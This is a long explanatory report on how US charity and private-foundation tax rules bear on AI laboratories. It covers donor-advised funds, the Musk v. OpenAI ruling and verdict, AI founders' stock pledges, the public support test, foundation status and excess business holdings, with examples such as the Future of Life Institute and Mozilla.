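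- Musk relied on a right that donors to these funds do keep, the right to advise on grants, and had used it to direct money to OpenAI.
- The trial court in *Pinkert* had itself distinguished cases about restricted gifts.

She also pointed out that the intermediaries had done what Musk advised, and that no party had identified an instance in which they hadn't. She wrote that ruling otherwise would "significantly reduce the enforcement of a large swath of charitable trusts". She found a genuine dispute of fact over whether Musk had attached the two conditions, and left that question for trial.

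The ruling gave donors more power to sue than they usually have, since enforcement falls mainly to attorneys general. It is also fragile, because a single trial judge made it before trial and read California law more generously to donors than OpenAI thought the state's courts allowed. OpenAI argued that no court had let someone who gave through a donor-advised fund or fiscal sponsor sue the charity that ultimately received the money.

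The ruling also fits awkwardly with the public support test. The judge looked through the intermediaries and treated Musk as the donor for trust law purposes, but a laboratory that counts such grants in full as public support has to treat the intermediary as the donor. Trust law and tax law can differ, and the ruling did not decide any tax question. Still, a donor who proves that conditions remained attached to money given through a fund or sponsor also gives good evidence that the money was earmarked.

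The trial began on 28 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Goldman (2026) reported in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI* that on 18 May the nine jurors took about two hours to find that Musk had sued too late. Their verdict was advisory, but the judge adopted it and dismissed the claims for breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. According to The Decoder (2026), the jurors answered only the verdict form's questions about time limits and did not decide whether Musk's gifts carried conditions or whether OpenAI broke them.

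A good deal of evidence supported the timing defence. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had sent Musk draft terms for a for-profit company in August 2018 and a draft announcement in March 2019. Musk answered that OpenAI changed gradually and that the full extent of the change became clear only in 2023.

The Washington Examiner and The Decoder both report that Musk intends to appeal, but not that he has filed. The Examiner's *Musk vows to appeal after losing case against OpenAI* quotes him as saying that the case would create "a precedent to loot charities". The judge suggested that an appeal would be difficult because when Musk knew enough to sue is a question of fact.

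Philanthropy Roundtable, a group that campaigns for charities to respect donors' wishes, complained in *Musk Lawsuit Raised Key Questions Impacting the Future of Philanthropy* that the verdict left the important questions open, including whether a donor can rely on an implied contract between a charity's founders. The trial could not have answered that question because Musk had dropped the implied contract claim in October 2025 to pursue unjust enrichment instead. But the group's broader complaint is fair, since a donor who wants a laboratory to stay open or nonprofit still does not know whether emails and shared understandings are enough. Such a donor would be wise to get the condition in writing. The group also promotes a model state law that would give donors a clear right to sue.

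### Stock pledges at Anthropic and OpenAI

The next large donors to AI laboratories may be people who work at AI companies. Anthropic priced its initial public offering at $83 a share on 18 November, and trading began on Nasdaq the next day. The company and some existing shareholders offered 980 million shares, worth about $81 billion (Anthropic 2026). AsiaOne's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall* (2026) puts the company's value at $1.5 trillion. Anthropic's seven co-founders have said they will give away 80 percent of their equity, which was worth $112 billion at the offering price.

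Employees can pledge shares too, and Anthropic matches them. Token Runner's *Five Percent, If* (2026) quotes the company as saying that about half its staff take part. Anthropic matches with Class N shares. These have no vote on most matters but generally become ordinary voting shares when the holder sells them to an unaffiliated buyer, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). A charity that keeps matched shares therefore gains almost no say over Anthropic. Much of this stock may go through donor-advised funds, since Anthropic works with providers such as Daffy. Many employees cannot sell or give away most of their shares until spring 2027.

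Anthropic also plans to commit 5 percent of its shares, about $75 billion at the listing value, to a new Public Benefit Fund. Anthropic's *Investing in the public benefit* (2026) says the commitment needs shareholders' approval, and that the board may add 2 percent for every 50 percent rise in the company's value above a baseline. The fund is a company that Anthropic wholly owns, not a 501(c)(3) charity. Any grants it made directly to a laboratory would presumably count as gifts from Anthropic, subject to the 2 percent cap. In all, Anthropic expects about 20 percent of its shares, roughly $300 billion at the listing value, to go to the public good.

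Much less is public about OpenAI. UCLA Law's *Anthropic, OpenAI Tax-Exempt IPO Move to Stoke Congress' Ire* reports that OpenAI's founders have also pledged to give large portions of their stock to charity after a listing. In May 2026, the company's offering was still only expected, and Goldman thought the verdict could clear the way for it.

Some members of Congress object to the tax treatment. Donors can deduct the full market value of the shares and also avoid tax on the gain, as the tax scholar Ellen Aprill explains in UCLA Law's summary. The critics are particularly concerned about the lost tax on gains. If the Anthropic founders' shares cost them almost nothing, selling all $112 billion worth would produce up to about $27 billion in federal capital gains tax. The Treasury's actual loss would be smaller, because the founders would probably not sell everything at once if they could not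 give it away, and any shares they held until death would escape income tax on the gain. The deduction is largely useless to someone giving away 80 percent of a fortune.

A more practical objection is that the money may go unspent. Allardice and Goldberg (2026), in *AI is creating a new wave of philanthropists*, expect many of the newly rich to put shares into a donor-advised fund before their companies go public, take the deduction and postpone choosing a charity. They run GiveDirectly and Founders Pledge, which compete for such donors' attention, but the incentive they describe is real. American donor-advised funds hold more than $300 billion, and sponsors typically charge fees on the assets they hold. The funds pay out about a quarter of their assets each year, though some of that only moves to other donor-advised funds. The law does not require them to pay out anything, whereas most private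 foundations must distribute about 5 percent a year.

### What the new money could do to nonprofit laboratories

Even a small share of this wealth would be large compared with the budgets of nonprofit laboratories. Nan Ransohoff of the payments company Stripe estimates, according to AsiaOne, that leading American AI firms' valuations could add at least $37 billion a year in intended giving. One percent of that would be $370 million, nearly twice what the Allen Institute for AI received in contributions in 2024. Most of the money may well go to global health, animal welfare or other causes, and donors may not give as much as they intend.

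A laboratory the size of METR would find seventeen large donors much more easily, since Anthropic alone has 5,300 employees, many of whom could become millionaires. The laboratory could then pass the public support test even without donor-advised funds. A single employee giving through such a fund could supply the whole budget, and the laboratory could still report 100 percent public support.

Having many wealthy donors could help laboratories that now rely on one or two grantmakers, because a laboratory with fifty such donors can risk offending one of them. However, donors who work at the same company are not independent sources of money, since their wealth rises and falls together. If Anthropic employees funded an organisation that evaluates Anthropic's models, they would also have a financial interest in the results. Giving shares away would only partly reduce that interest, since most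 donors would probably keep some, and the value of a fund that still holds shares changes with the share price.

The existing safety funders may not provide much of a counterweight. Coefficient Giving, known as Open Philanthropy until 2025, has directed more than $8 billion across its causes since 2014. Its main backers, Dustin Moskovitz and Cari Tuna, invested early in Anthropic. In 2025 they moved their stake into a nonprofit they have not named, to avoid profiting personally, but that nonprofit will still have less to give if Anthropic's shares fall. A laboratory funded from all these sources could lose much of its income at once. The risk is greatest for a group that argues for slowing AI development, because its success could shrink the fortunes that fund it.

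### Whether an intermediary restrains the donor

Donor-advised funds arguably limit donors' control. The donor cannot take the money back or legally force a grant, and a penalty tax applies if a grant gives the donor more than an incidental benefit. OpenAI argued in Musk's case that Vanguard's and Fidelity's rules did not let donors attach binding conditions to grants. Donors therefore have less legal power than they would over a private foundation whose board they appoint. They can also give anonymously, and a laboratory cannot try to please a donor if it does not know who they are.

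In practice, the donor keeps the most important power, which is to stop giving. Musk threatened to use it in September 2017, when he told OpenAI's other founders that he would stop funding it until they made "a firm commitment to stay" with the nonprofit. Giving through intermediaries did not weaken that threat. Altman replied the next day that he was still enthusiastic about the nonprofit structure, and two months later OpenAI's leaders presented Musk with ways to raise more charitable money.

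The threat did not produce a lasting commitment, though. That November, Greg Brockman, another co-founder, wrote privately that he could not say they were committed to the nonprofit. Musk had also proposed attaching OpenAI to the carmaker Tesla as "its cash cow", so he was not simply defending a charity against commerce. The episode suggests that a large donor can extract promises but may struggle to hold the recipient to them, and that a donor's wishes are not a reliable guide to a safety mission.

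On balance, donor-advised funds and fiscal sponsors are a weak check on donors. Donors who use them give up some legal rights, most of which they would also lose by giving directly to a public charity, but they keep the influence that comes from being able to fund next year's budget. These arrangements also make that influence harder to see. The public learned the details of Musk's gifts through a lawsuit, not from OpenAI's tax returns. To find out how much a laboratory depends on one person, its board has to add up the advised grants itself, and it can do so only if the funds' sponsors pass on the donors' names.

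## What happens when a nonprofit fails the test

A laboratory fails the public support test if it misses both the one-third test and the 10 percent fallback and cannot qualify another way, such as under the test for charities that earn fees. It keeps its public charity status the first year it fails. If it fails again the following year, it "tips" and becomes a private foundation.

### Two failed years

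After two failures in a row, a charity risks becoming a private foundation from the first day of the second failed year, according to the IRS's *Implementation of Form 990* (2011). A laboratory that passes for 2025 and then fails twice would go through these stages:

| Tax year | Result | Status | Return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | Pass | Public charity | Form 990 |
| 2026 | Fail | Public charity, because of the 2025 result | Form 990 |
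| 2027 | Fail | Private foundation from 1 January, for limited purposes | Form 990-PF |
| 2028 | No longer matters | Private foundation for all purposes | Form 990-PF |

The laboratory cannot be sure that it has failed the test for 2027 until the year is over, and by then it has been a foundation for twelve months. The rules allow for this, so for 2027 it only has to file the foundation return, pay the 1.39 percent tax on its investment income and follow the rules on ending foundation status. The restrictions on dealings with insiders, shareholdings and payouts start in 2028.

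The laboratory does its own calculation and does not need to wait for an IRS ruling. Under the IRS's *Instructions for Form 990-PF* (2021), it ticks a box on its first foundation return marked "Initial return of a former public charity". As a private foundation, it can no longer withhold its large donors' names from the public version of its return. The public can then see that it failed the test because it depended on one donor, which may be unwelcome to a donor who wanted to stay anonymous.

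If the laboratory passes for 2027, it stays a public charity and the 2026 failure has no further effect. If it fails again, it becomes a private foundation and remains one until it formally ends that status, even if it passes for 2028.

Most donors may rely on the IRS's online list of charities until the IRS announces a change, so someone who gives in 2027 normally keeps the larger deduction for gifts to public charities. A donor who caused the change, or knew about it, loses this protection. The IRS generally does not hold donors responsible for the change if their gifts in a year are no more than about a quarter of the charity's support over the previous five years. A director who has seen the charity's support figures cannot claim ignorance, and in small laboratories the largest donor is often a director.

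### Why other funders may withdraw

A private foundation can give to a public charity with little paperwork. If it gives to another private foundation, it must supervise the grant, a duty called expenditure responsibility. The funder has to:

1. look into the recipient's people, history and finances before making the grant;
2. sign an agreement that commits the recipient to spend the money only on the stated purpose, return anything it does not spend that way, and keep it out of lobbying and election campaigns;
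3. collect a report every year on how the recipient has spent the money;
4. report the grant to the IRS on its own return until the recipient has spent it all.

A funder that skips these steps owes a tax of 20 percent of the grant, so skipping them on a $500,000 grant to a tipped laboratory would cost the funder another $100,000. Managers who knowingly approved the grant may owe tax too. If the funder does not correct the mistake, it owes a further tax equal to the whole grant.

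The payout requirement adds a second problem, because a foundation usually cannot count a grant to an ordinary private foundation towards the 5 percent it must distribute. The grant counts only if the recipient spends the money by the end of the following tax year and keeps records to prove it. Charities that run donor-advised funds also have to supervise grants to ordinary private foundations, and many would rather refuse to make them.

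A large grantmaker with staff lawyers can handle all this easily, but a family foundation with one part-time employee may decide that a $50,000 grant is not worth the trouble. The funders most likely to leave are therefore the small and medium-sized ones whose gifts the laboratory needs to recover its public support. If they leave and the main donor stays, the laboratory becomes more dependent on one donor, which the rule was meant to discourage.

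### Ending foundation status

A nonprofit that becomes a private foundation by failing the test does not owe a termination tax for that, but it can owe one if it tries to leave foundation status the wrong way. A foundation that simply notifies the IRS that it is ending its status owes either its net assets or all the tax that it and its large donors have saved through its exemption, with interest, whichever is less. Suppose a laboratory has $3 million left, and a donor who gave it $14 million saved $4.9 million in income tax. The laboratory would owe the whole $3 million. Congress evidently wanted to stop donors from taking deductions and then moving the money out of charity. Few foundations pay the tax because they can avoid it.

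One way for a nonprofit to end its private foundation status is to give all its net assets to organizations that have each been public charities for at least 60 months. A university, for example, could take over a laboratory's staff, models and remaining money and continue its work, but the laboratory's board would lose control of them and the laboratory would no longer exist as a separate institution.

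The other way to end private foundation status is to operate as a public charity for 60 months. The foundation must notify the IRS before the period begins, and the period must start on the first day of a tax year. The foundation must meet the public support test for the 60 months as a whole, then show the IRS within 90 days that it did. Money from before the period does not count, so an old $14 million gift no longer lowers the foundation's public support percentage.

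A laboratory that discovers in early 2028 that it tipped into private foundation status in 2027 could start the 60-month process on 1 January 2029 and finish at the end of 2033. That would be seven years after the end of its first failed year, a long time in AI. Funders could return sooner, because the IRS can issue an advance ruling that the laboratory is likely to succeed. Donors and grantmakers may then generally treat it as a public charity during the 60 months. If it fails, it owes the tax on investment income that it would have paid as a foundation, with interest.

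### One laboratory with two possible sets of donors

A laboratory might receive $20 million over five years, $14 million of it directly from one donor. Under the 2 percent cap, only $400,000 of that donor's money counts as public support. The result depends on who gave the other $6 million.

If thousands of people gave the $6 million in small amounts, public support is $6.4 million, or 32 percent. That is just short of one third but well above the 10 percent fallback, so the laboratory would probably remain a public charity. If three people gave $2 million each, only $400,000 from each counts. Public support is then $1.6 million, or 8 percent, and a second such year would make the laboratory a private foundation.

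| Remedy | $6 million from small donors | $6 million from three donors |
|---|---|---|
| No change | 32% | 8% |
| New small gifts needed to reach one third | About $390,000 | About $6.8 million |
| Exclude the $14 million as an unusual grant | 100% | 6% |
| Receive the $14 million through a fiscal sponsor, without earmarking | 100% | 76% |
| Become a private operating foundation | No percentage needed | No percentage needed |

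Finding more donors is the most direct remedy because it reduces a nonprofit's dependence on its main donor. The laboratory with three other donors would need only about $410,000 in new small gifts to reach 10 percent, although it would then have to persuade the IRS that it is publicly supported. The laboratory at 32 percent could also pass by accepting about $850,000 less from its main donor, but that would leave it poorer and hardly more independent.

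Excluding the large gift as an unusual grant helps only a laboratory that already has broad support. With three other donors, the exclusion lowers the public support percentage from 8 to 6, because the cap on how much of each donor's giving counts shrinks along with total support. A founder's gift would not count as unexpected or disinterested. The IRS's safe harbour for unusual grants also covers at most one year of running costs, and the $14 million would pay for three and a half years at $4 million a year.

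Using a fiscal sponsor improves the public support percentage most, but the laboratory cannot reroute gifts it has already received. The laboratory could also remain a project inside the sponsor, with no public support test of its own. A sponsor with $500 million in five-year support could count $10 million of the $14 million gift as public support, and the other $4 million would barely change its percentage. But the sponsor's board would have the final say over the laboratory's money, and probably over whether to release a model.

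### Private operating foundations

The IRS requires a private operating foundation to spend directly on its own work at least 85 percent of its adjusted net income or of its minimum investment return, whichever is smaller. Adjusted net income is roughly what it earns, leaving out gifts and long-term capital gains, minus the cost of earning it. The minimum investment return is 5 percent of its investment assets. The foundation must also pass one of three tests:

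- **Assets:** it uses at least 65 percent of its assets directly in its charitable work.
- **Endowment:** it spends at least two thirds of its minimum investment return on that work, or about 3.3 percent of its investment assets.
- **Support:** at least 85 percent of its support, apart from investment income, comes from the public and from five or more unrelated exempt organisations. No single one of those organisations may provide more than 25 percent of its support, and investment income may not exceed half.

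Most laboratories would pass easily. If the imaginary laboratory has $4 million invested, its minimum investment return is $200,000. The 85 percent test would then require it to spend at most $170,000 a year on its own research, and the endowment test would require about $133,000. It spends about $4 million. The number of donors matters only if the laboratory chooses the support test.

An operating foundation is exempt from the ordinary payout requirement, and its donors keep the larger deductions. Other foundations can usually count their grants to it towards their own payouts, and donor-advised funds can give to it without special supervision. Foundations that give to it must still supervise their grants, and it remains subject to the limits on owning companies and dealing with insiders. This status is tolerable for a laboratory that pays its own researchers, owns no company and does no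 business with its patron, but it is a poor fit for one that wants to control a commercial developer.

A long-established charity that fails the test may qualify as an "exempt operating foundation", which pays no tax on investment income and can receive grants from other foundations without their having to supervise the money. It must have been publicly supported for at least ten years. Large donors and their families may hold no more than a quarter of its board seats, and none of them may be an officer. A laboratory with a long record of broad support could use this status if one enormous gift made it fail the test, but a young laboratory built around a founder could not.

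The Allen Institute for AI is the clearest example of an operating foundation among AI developers, based on the box it ticked on its 2024 return. Even if it had invested all of its $139 million in assets, spending $5.9 million on its own work would have been enough to meet the 85 percent test, a requirement that would hardly constrain a laboratory of its size.

The Allen Institute is also the AI developer whose filings look most like tipping into foundation status, because it switched from the public charity return to the foundation return for 2023. The switch does not prove that it failed the public support test twice, since a charity can also ask the IRS to reclassify it as a foundation. A directory lists it as a public charity with a ruling from August 2025, which is harder to explain because fewer than 60 months had passed since the switch. The listing could reflect an advance ruling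 at the start of a 60-month period or a successful claim to public charity status on other grounds.

The Astera Institute appears to be an ordinary foundation, because it reported a required payout of $125.8 million for 2024, and foundations that claim operating status skip that part of the return. To become an operating foundation, it might have to spend more than $100 million a year directly on its own programmes, unless its adjusted net income was much lower than its minimum investment return. The operating form is therefore much better suited to a laboratory that spends its gifts as they arrive than to one with a $2.6 billion endowment.

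### The Future of Life Institute and Vitalik Buterin's gift

The Future of Life Institute shows that a charity can receive a gift far too large for the public support test and still avoid becoming a private foundation. The donor was Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. Intellispect's *Future Of Life Institute* shows contributions of $670.5 million for 2021, including $665.9 million in noncash assets. Revenue was lower, at $549.5 million, because the institute lost $123.6 million selling assets.

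The institute had been a small charity until then. According to ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*, it received $481,825 in contributions in 2020 and never more than $3.3 million in any earlier year. From 2017 to 2021, its contributions and investment income came to about $681 million. If Buterin gave all the noncash assets, the cap would have let about $13.6 million of his gift count as public support. Even if every other donation counted in full, public support would have been at most 3.8 percent. Under the test for charities that earn fees, none of the gift would have counted, and public support would have been at most 1.8 percent. The 2022 result would have been no better, since the gift was still in the five-year window and the institute raised only $21,898 that year.

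Under the ordinary calculation, the institute would have become a private foundation at the start of 2022, but it kept filing Form 990. It may have excluded the gift as an unusual grant, and it had a good case for doing so. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes the gift as unconditional and says Buterin has no formal or informal role in its decisions. Without the gift, public support for 2017 to 2021 could have been as high as 83 percent, depending on how many other donors exceeded the cap. Alternatively, the institute may have changed its legal basis before a second failure could count. Its later returns show that it made this change at some point, but they don't show which explanation is correct for 2022.

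The Future of Life Institute now qualifies as a supporting organisation, which does not have to meet a public support percentage itself, according to its *Financial Statements* for 2025. Its 2024 return, reproduced by Siviq, names the Future of Life Foundation as the charity it supports and reports that the same people form a majority on both boards. The institute counted all $17.4 million it spent that year, including grants to other groups, as support for the foundation, reasoning that the two have the same mission.

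Most of Buterin's money had left the Future of Life Institute by the end of 2022. That year the institute granted $372.7 million and lost $150.8 million on investments, according to its accounts, and its net assets fell from $537 million to $11.6 million. Kindora's *Future of Life Institute* lists grants of $162.6 million to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a related charity in Nevada, and $25 million to establish the Future of Life Foundation. At least $170 million of the 2022 grants must have gone to recipients missing from Kindora's list.

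Lightcone works much like an endowment for the institute. It is also a supporting organisation of the Future of Life Foundation, and all four of its directors in 2022 sat on the institute's board, according to the Siviq copy of its return. That year Lightcone gave $10 million to a donor-advised fund and said it "closely advises and monitors" the fund's spending. It granted the institute $21.05 million in 2024, according to Kindora's *Lightcone Foundation*, and $45.2 million in 2025.

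The Future of Life Institute has received more than 1,800 donations since it began and aims to diversify its funding, but a single donor, evidently Lightcone, supplied 99 percent of its revenue in 2025. Individual and new donors gave only $85,000 in 2024, according to an earlier version of the institute's *Finances*.

All of this appears to be within the rules, and the large reserve has helped the mission by making it much easier for the institute to refuse money from AI companies and campaign against their plans. Foundation status would have added restrictions because of a gift that made the institute more independent and came from a donor who asked for no control. But the arrangement leaves a small, overlapping group of directors in charge of hundreds of millions of dollars with little outside scrutiny, since they do not have to persuade new donors.

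The arrangement also depends on the Future of Life Foundation remaining a public charity. Holdings' *Future of Life Foundation* lists it as one, with an IRS ruling from January 2023. If the IRS accepted it as publicly supported from the start, its grace period ends with the 2026 tax year. It would then have to pass the public support test itself, and if it failed and became a private foundation, the institute and Lightcone could lose the basis for their own status.

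### Mozilla's search royalties

The Mozilla Foundation instead relied on the 10 percent fallback during an IRS audit. Most of its money came from Google, which paid to place its search engine in the Firefox browser. The foundation's *2006 audited financial statement* reports search royalties of $50.5 million for 2005 and $61.5 million for 2006.

Calling the payments royalties helped Mozilla with its tax bill but hurt its case for charitable status. A charity generally pays no tax on royalties, even those unrelated to its purpose, but it would owe tax on the profit of an unrelated business. Royalties don't count as public support, but they do count in total support, so tens of millions of dollars from Google pushed Mozilla's percentage down. Tom's Hardware's *Mozilla Settles With IRS and pays $1.5 Million* is therefore only partly right in describing royalties as excluded from the public support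 test.

The Register (2008) reported that Mozilla's public support was below one third but above 10 percent, and that it was relying on the fallback. The IRS was also examining whether Mozilla owed tax on its search revenue for 2004 and 2005. Mozilla had set aside $14.8 million by the end of 2007 in case it lost.

The audit opened in 2008 and ended in a settlement four years later. Mozilla paid $1.5 million, a tenth of the $15 million reserve it then released, according to *Mozilla Foundation IRS audit now closed* (Baker, 2012). Mitchell Baker, who chaired the foundation, called this a very positive result. However, a settlement sets no precedent on whether the payments at issue in the audit are royalties. Mozilla kept its status, and its 2021 Form 990 still lists it as a public charity.

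An AI laboratory that licenses a model to a technology company could face the same problem. If it received $20 million in gifts and $60 million in royalties over five years, its public support could not exceed 25 percent, however many people gave. It would then have to rely on the fallback, as Mozilla did, and might need to hold money in reserve for years while the IRS decided.

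## What a private foundation may own, fund and pay for

An AI laboratory that begins as a private foundation, or tips into being one, comes under six federal taxes that ordinary public charities escape. One is a tax on investment income. The other five penalise particular conduct, usually in two stages: a moderate tax comes first, and a much larger one follows if nobody corrects the problem. The U.S. Code sets these rates:

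| Section | What triggers the tax | First tax | Later tax |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4940 | Investment income | 1.39% of net investment income | None |
| 4941 | A forbidden deal with a disqualified person | 10% of the amount involved, each year | 200% |
| 4942 | Paying out too little | 30% of the shortfall, each year | 100% |
| 4943 | Owning too much of a company | 10% of the excess, each year | 200% |
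| 4944 | Careless investment | 10% of the investment, each year | 25% |
| 4945 | Lobbying and other barred spending | 20% of the spending | 100% |

The foundation pays all of these taxes except the one on forbidden deals, which the insider pays. The period for correcting a violation generally ends 90 days after the IRS mails a formal notice demanding the later tax. Court proceedings can extend it, according to the IRS's *Correction period*.

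Managers who knowingly approve a forbidden deal, investment or expense owe a separate tax, but the law caps it at $10,000 or $20,000 per act at each stage. A director who knowingly approved $100 million of lobbying would at first owe only $10,000. The penalties on the foundation and its donors matter far more at the scale of AI budgets.

The tax on investment income is the mildest of the six. Operating foundations pay it too, according to the IRS's *Tax on net investment income*. If a foundation sold $2 billion of donated AI shares that had cost the donor almost nothing, it would owe about $28 million. A founder who sold the same shares personally could owe $476 million.

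### Deals with insiders

The self-dealing rule forbids most transactions between a foundation and its disqualified persons, even on terms that favour the foundation. These include large donors, directors and senior managers, their families, and companies in which such people together hold more than 35 percent of the votes. The U.S. Code bars sales, leases, loans and the supply of goods or services between disqualified persons and the foundation, as well as any use of the foundation's assets for their benefit. Disqualified persons may still lend the foundation money without interest, or give it goods and services free, for its charitable work.

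A cloud company that is one of a laboratory's largest donors can give it computing for free without owing tax, but owes tax if it sells the computing, even at a discount. Suppose the company sells the laboratory computing worth $10 million for $8 million. The laboratory saves $2 million, but the company owes 10 percent of the higher figure, or $1 million, for each year or part of a year until it corrects the deal. If it never does, it owes at least another $20 million.

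To correct a deal, the insider must undo it as far as possible and leave the foundation no worse off than if the insider had acted under the highest fiduciary standards.

A foundation may provide goods and services to insiders on terms no better than it offers the public. The founder's start-up can therefore download a model that the laboratory has released to everyone, but private early access would probably be self-dealing. The foundation can also pay a founder a reasonable salary for necessary research or management. If the salary is too high, the tax applies only to the excess. The insider rules for public charities treat most deals this way.

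Under the rule, a foundation may not agree to pay a senior government official unless the official is due to leave government within 90 days and the agreement is to employ them afterward. A laboratory bound by the rule therefore cannot settle terms with the head of a government AI testing office a year before that person leaves.

### The yearly payout

The payout requirement is about 5 percent of investment assets, and the foundation has until the end of the following tax year to meet it. Spending on its own research counts, as do most grants to public charities. Equipment purchases also count, so a laboratory that spends $50 million on chips for its research can count the full amount at once. The chips are then excluded from the assets on which it calculates the 5 percent. If it later sells them, it must generally add the proceeds to that year's requirement under the U.S. Code.

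According to the IRS's *Taxes on failure to distribute income*, a foundation can set money aside for certain major projects for up to 60 months, which might suit a laboratory saving for a large training run. It can also carry forward excess payouts for five years. A foundation with the Astera Institute's 2024 payout requirement of $125.8 million that paid out nothing would owe $37.7 million in tax for each year or part of a year that the shortfall lasted. If it still had not made up the shortfall 90 days after the IRS notified it, it would owe another $125.8 million.

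The payout requirement can also reduce a large shareholding over time. AI companies often pay no dividends, so a foundation whose only asset is AI shares has to raise cash elsewhere, sell shares or give them to other charities. If it sells or gives away 5 percent of its remaining shares every year, it has slightly less than half of them after fourteen years, regardless of the share price. A foundation could therefore lose its influence over a company even if the law set no limit on ownership.

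A foundation's grant to a charity that the foundation or its disqualified persons control generally does not count toward its required payout, even if the recipient is a public charity with thousands of donors. Suppose a founder's foundation chooses most of a laboratory's directors and gives the laboratory $20 million in 2027. As with a grant to an ordinary private foundation, the money counts only if the laboratory spends an equal amount on charitable work by the end of 2028, in addition to any payout the laboratory itself must make. If the laboratory keeps $10 million for a training run in 2029, at least that half does not count. If the laboratory is a supporting organisation that a disqualified person controls, none of the grant counts.

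Without this rule, a foundation could meet its payout requirement by moving money between two organizations it runs. The rule also makes it harder for a funder to control a laboratory's board while also giving the laboratory long-term funding. An AI safety funder that wants to build up a laboratory's reserves would do better to hold only a minority of the board seats.

### The 20 percent limit on owning a company

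A foundation and its disqualified persons may together hold 20 percent of the votes in a company. The foundation's own limit is whatever the insiders leave:

```
permitted votes = 20% - votes held by disqualified persons
```

Suppose a founder gives 30 percent of an AI company to a foundation and keeps 10 percent, and each share has one vote. The foundation may hold 10 percent. The other 20 percent counts as excess business holdings, so the foundation has to dispose of two thirds of the gift.

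The foundation has five years to do so. The Treasury can allow five more for an unusually large gift of diverse or complex holdings. To get the extension, the foundation must have tried hard to sell, and must submit a plan to the Treasury and the state attorney general before the first five years end. Shares in a single listed AI company would probably not qualify unless the company's structure were complex.

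If the company is worth $10 billion when the time runs out, the excess is worth $2 billion and the first tax is $200 million a year. According to the IRS's *Taxes on excess business holdings*, the agency can cancel this tax if the foundation had reasonable cause and sells the excess within the correction period. The later tax would be $4 billion, more than the foundation's $3 billion stake.

A foundation has five years to sell excess shares it receives by gift or bequest, but not excess shares it buys. If the founder buys shares that push the total above 20 percent, the foundation has 90 days after learning of the purchase to sell the excess, or longer if securities law prevents a sale. The founder cannot reduce the amount the foundation must sell by selling their own shares during those 90 days, according to the IRS's *Excess business holdings of private foundation defined*.

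The limit rises to 35 percent if outsiders have effective control of the company. In the example, the foundation and the founder together hold 40 percent, so the foundation would have to sell only 5 percentage points and could keep 25 percent. Outside control is difficult to prove because the IRS's *Rev. Rul. 81-111* (1981) requires evidence that an outsider, or a cohesive group of them, actually controls the company, not just that the foundation and its insiders don't.

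In the ruling, as in the example after the sale, the foundation and its insiders held 35 percent and outsiders held 65 percent. The higher limit applied if one person owned the 65 percent, but not if several people owned it and had no voting agreement. In effect, a foundation may keep the extra votes only when someone else already runs the company. The higher limit would therefore probably not apply to an AI company owned by many venture funds, employees and small investors.

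The foundation and the founder have several ways to comply:

| Remedy | Foundation's votes | Founder's votes |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation sells 20 points | 10% | 10% |
| Outsiders prove to have control, and the foundation sells 5 points | 25% | 10% |
| Founder sells everything, and the foundation sells 10 points | 20% | 0% |
| Company turns 25 of the foundation's 30 points into nonvoting shares | 6.7% | 13.3% |
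| Company doubles its share count by selling new shares to outsiders | 15% | 5% |

A foundation may hold any amount of nonvoting stock as long as its disqualified persons have no more than 20 percent of the votes. Converting shares to nonvoting stock therefore lets the foundation keep its full 30 percent of the company's value while giving up most of its votes. It has to convert 25 points rather than 20 because removing votes from the total raises everyone else's percentage. The new share issue is more plausible than it looks because AI companies raise so much money, but relying on it would be risky.

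A foundation and its related foundations may also hold up to 2 percent of a company's votes and 2 percent of its value, however much the insiders own. If the founder had kept 25 percent, the foundation could keep only this much. If the foundations go even slightly over the allowance, their whole holding counts as excess.

The foundation cannot solve the problem by selling its shares to the founder, because that would be self-dealing. The company can buy the shares back, but if insiders hold more than 35 percent of its votes, it must make the same offer to every holder of that class of shares at no less than market value.

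The foundation also can't easily protect the mission through the terms of a sale. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Imposition of Tax on Excess Business Holdings of Private Foundations* treats shares sold with a material restriction as still belonging to the foundation. A requirement that the buyer vote for a particular safety policy would probably count as one. The regulation exempts restrictions that follow from the original gift, so a donor who wants lasting conditions should write them in before giving the shares.

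A special class of shares would not get around the limit either. The IRS counts the foundation's share of all the votes across classes, so owning half of a class that has 60 percent of the votes counts as holding 30 percent. A share that let the foundation choose most of an AI company's board would presumably breach the limit even if it carried no right to profit.

The limit applies only to a "business enterprise". That term excludes a functionally related business, whose work is itself part of the foundation's charitable work, and a company that gets at least 95 percent of its gross income from passive sources. Royalties count as passive income, so a foundation might argue that it can own a company that only licenses a finished model. The argument would be much weaker if the company also ran the model on its own computers for customers or kept improving it under contract.

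Most of the new AI fortunes are unlikely to reach the limit of 20 percent of a company. The shares that Anthropic's seven co-founders have pledged come to about 7.5 percent of the company by value. If all seven gave to one foundation, their combined holding, including what they kept, would be about 9.3 percent by value, although their share of the votes may not match exactly. The law applies the same limit to donor-advised funds and counts the donor's shares together with each fund's. The rule mainly constrains a founder who owns a large part of a company and wants to leave that stake to a foundation.

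### The Newman's Own exception

Since 2018, a foundation has been able to own all of a company under an exception named after Newman's Own, the food company that the actor Paul Newman left to his foundation. The foundation must hold 100 percent of the voting stock throughout the year and must not have bought any of its interest. The company must give it all its net operating income within 120 days of the end of the year. The remaining conditions keep the donor away from the business:

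- No substantial contributor to the foundation, or member of a contributor's family, may be a director, officer, manager, employee or contractor of the company.
- Most of the foundation's directors must be people who are neither directors or officers of the company nor relatives of a substantial contributor.
- The company may not have any loan outstanding to a substantial contributor or a contributor's family.

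A founder who gave an AI company to a foundation would therefore have to leave it and could not return, even as a consultant. That would be hard for a laboratory built around one researcher. The founder would also lose formal authority over the company's safety decisions.

The profit rule covers only net operating income, which is what remains after deductible expenses, tax and a reasonable reserve for working capital and other business needs. A young AI company that spends all its revenue on research may have nothing to distribute. A company also pays its lenders before the foundation. If it earned $1 billion before interest, paid $300 million in interest and then paid 21 percent corporate tax on the rest, it would have $553 million left. If it kept $100 million as a reserve, the foundation would receive $453 million.

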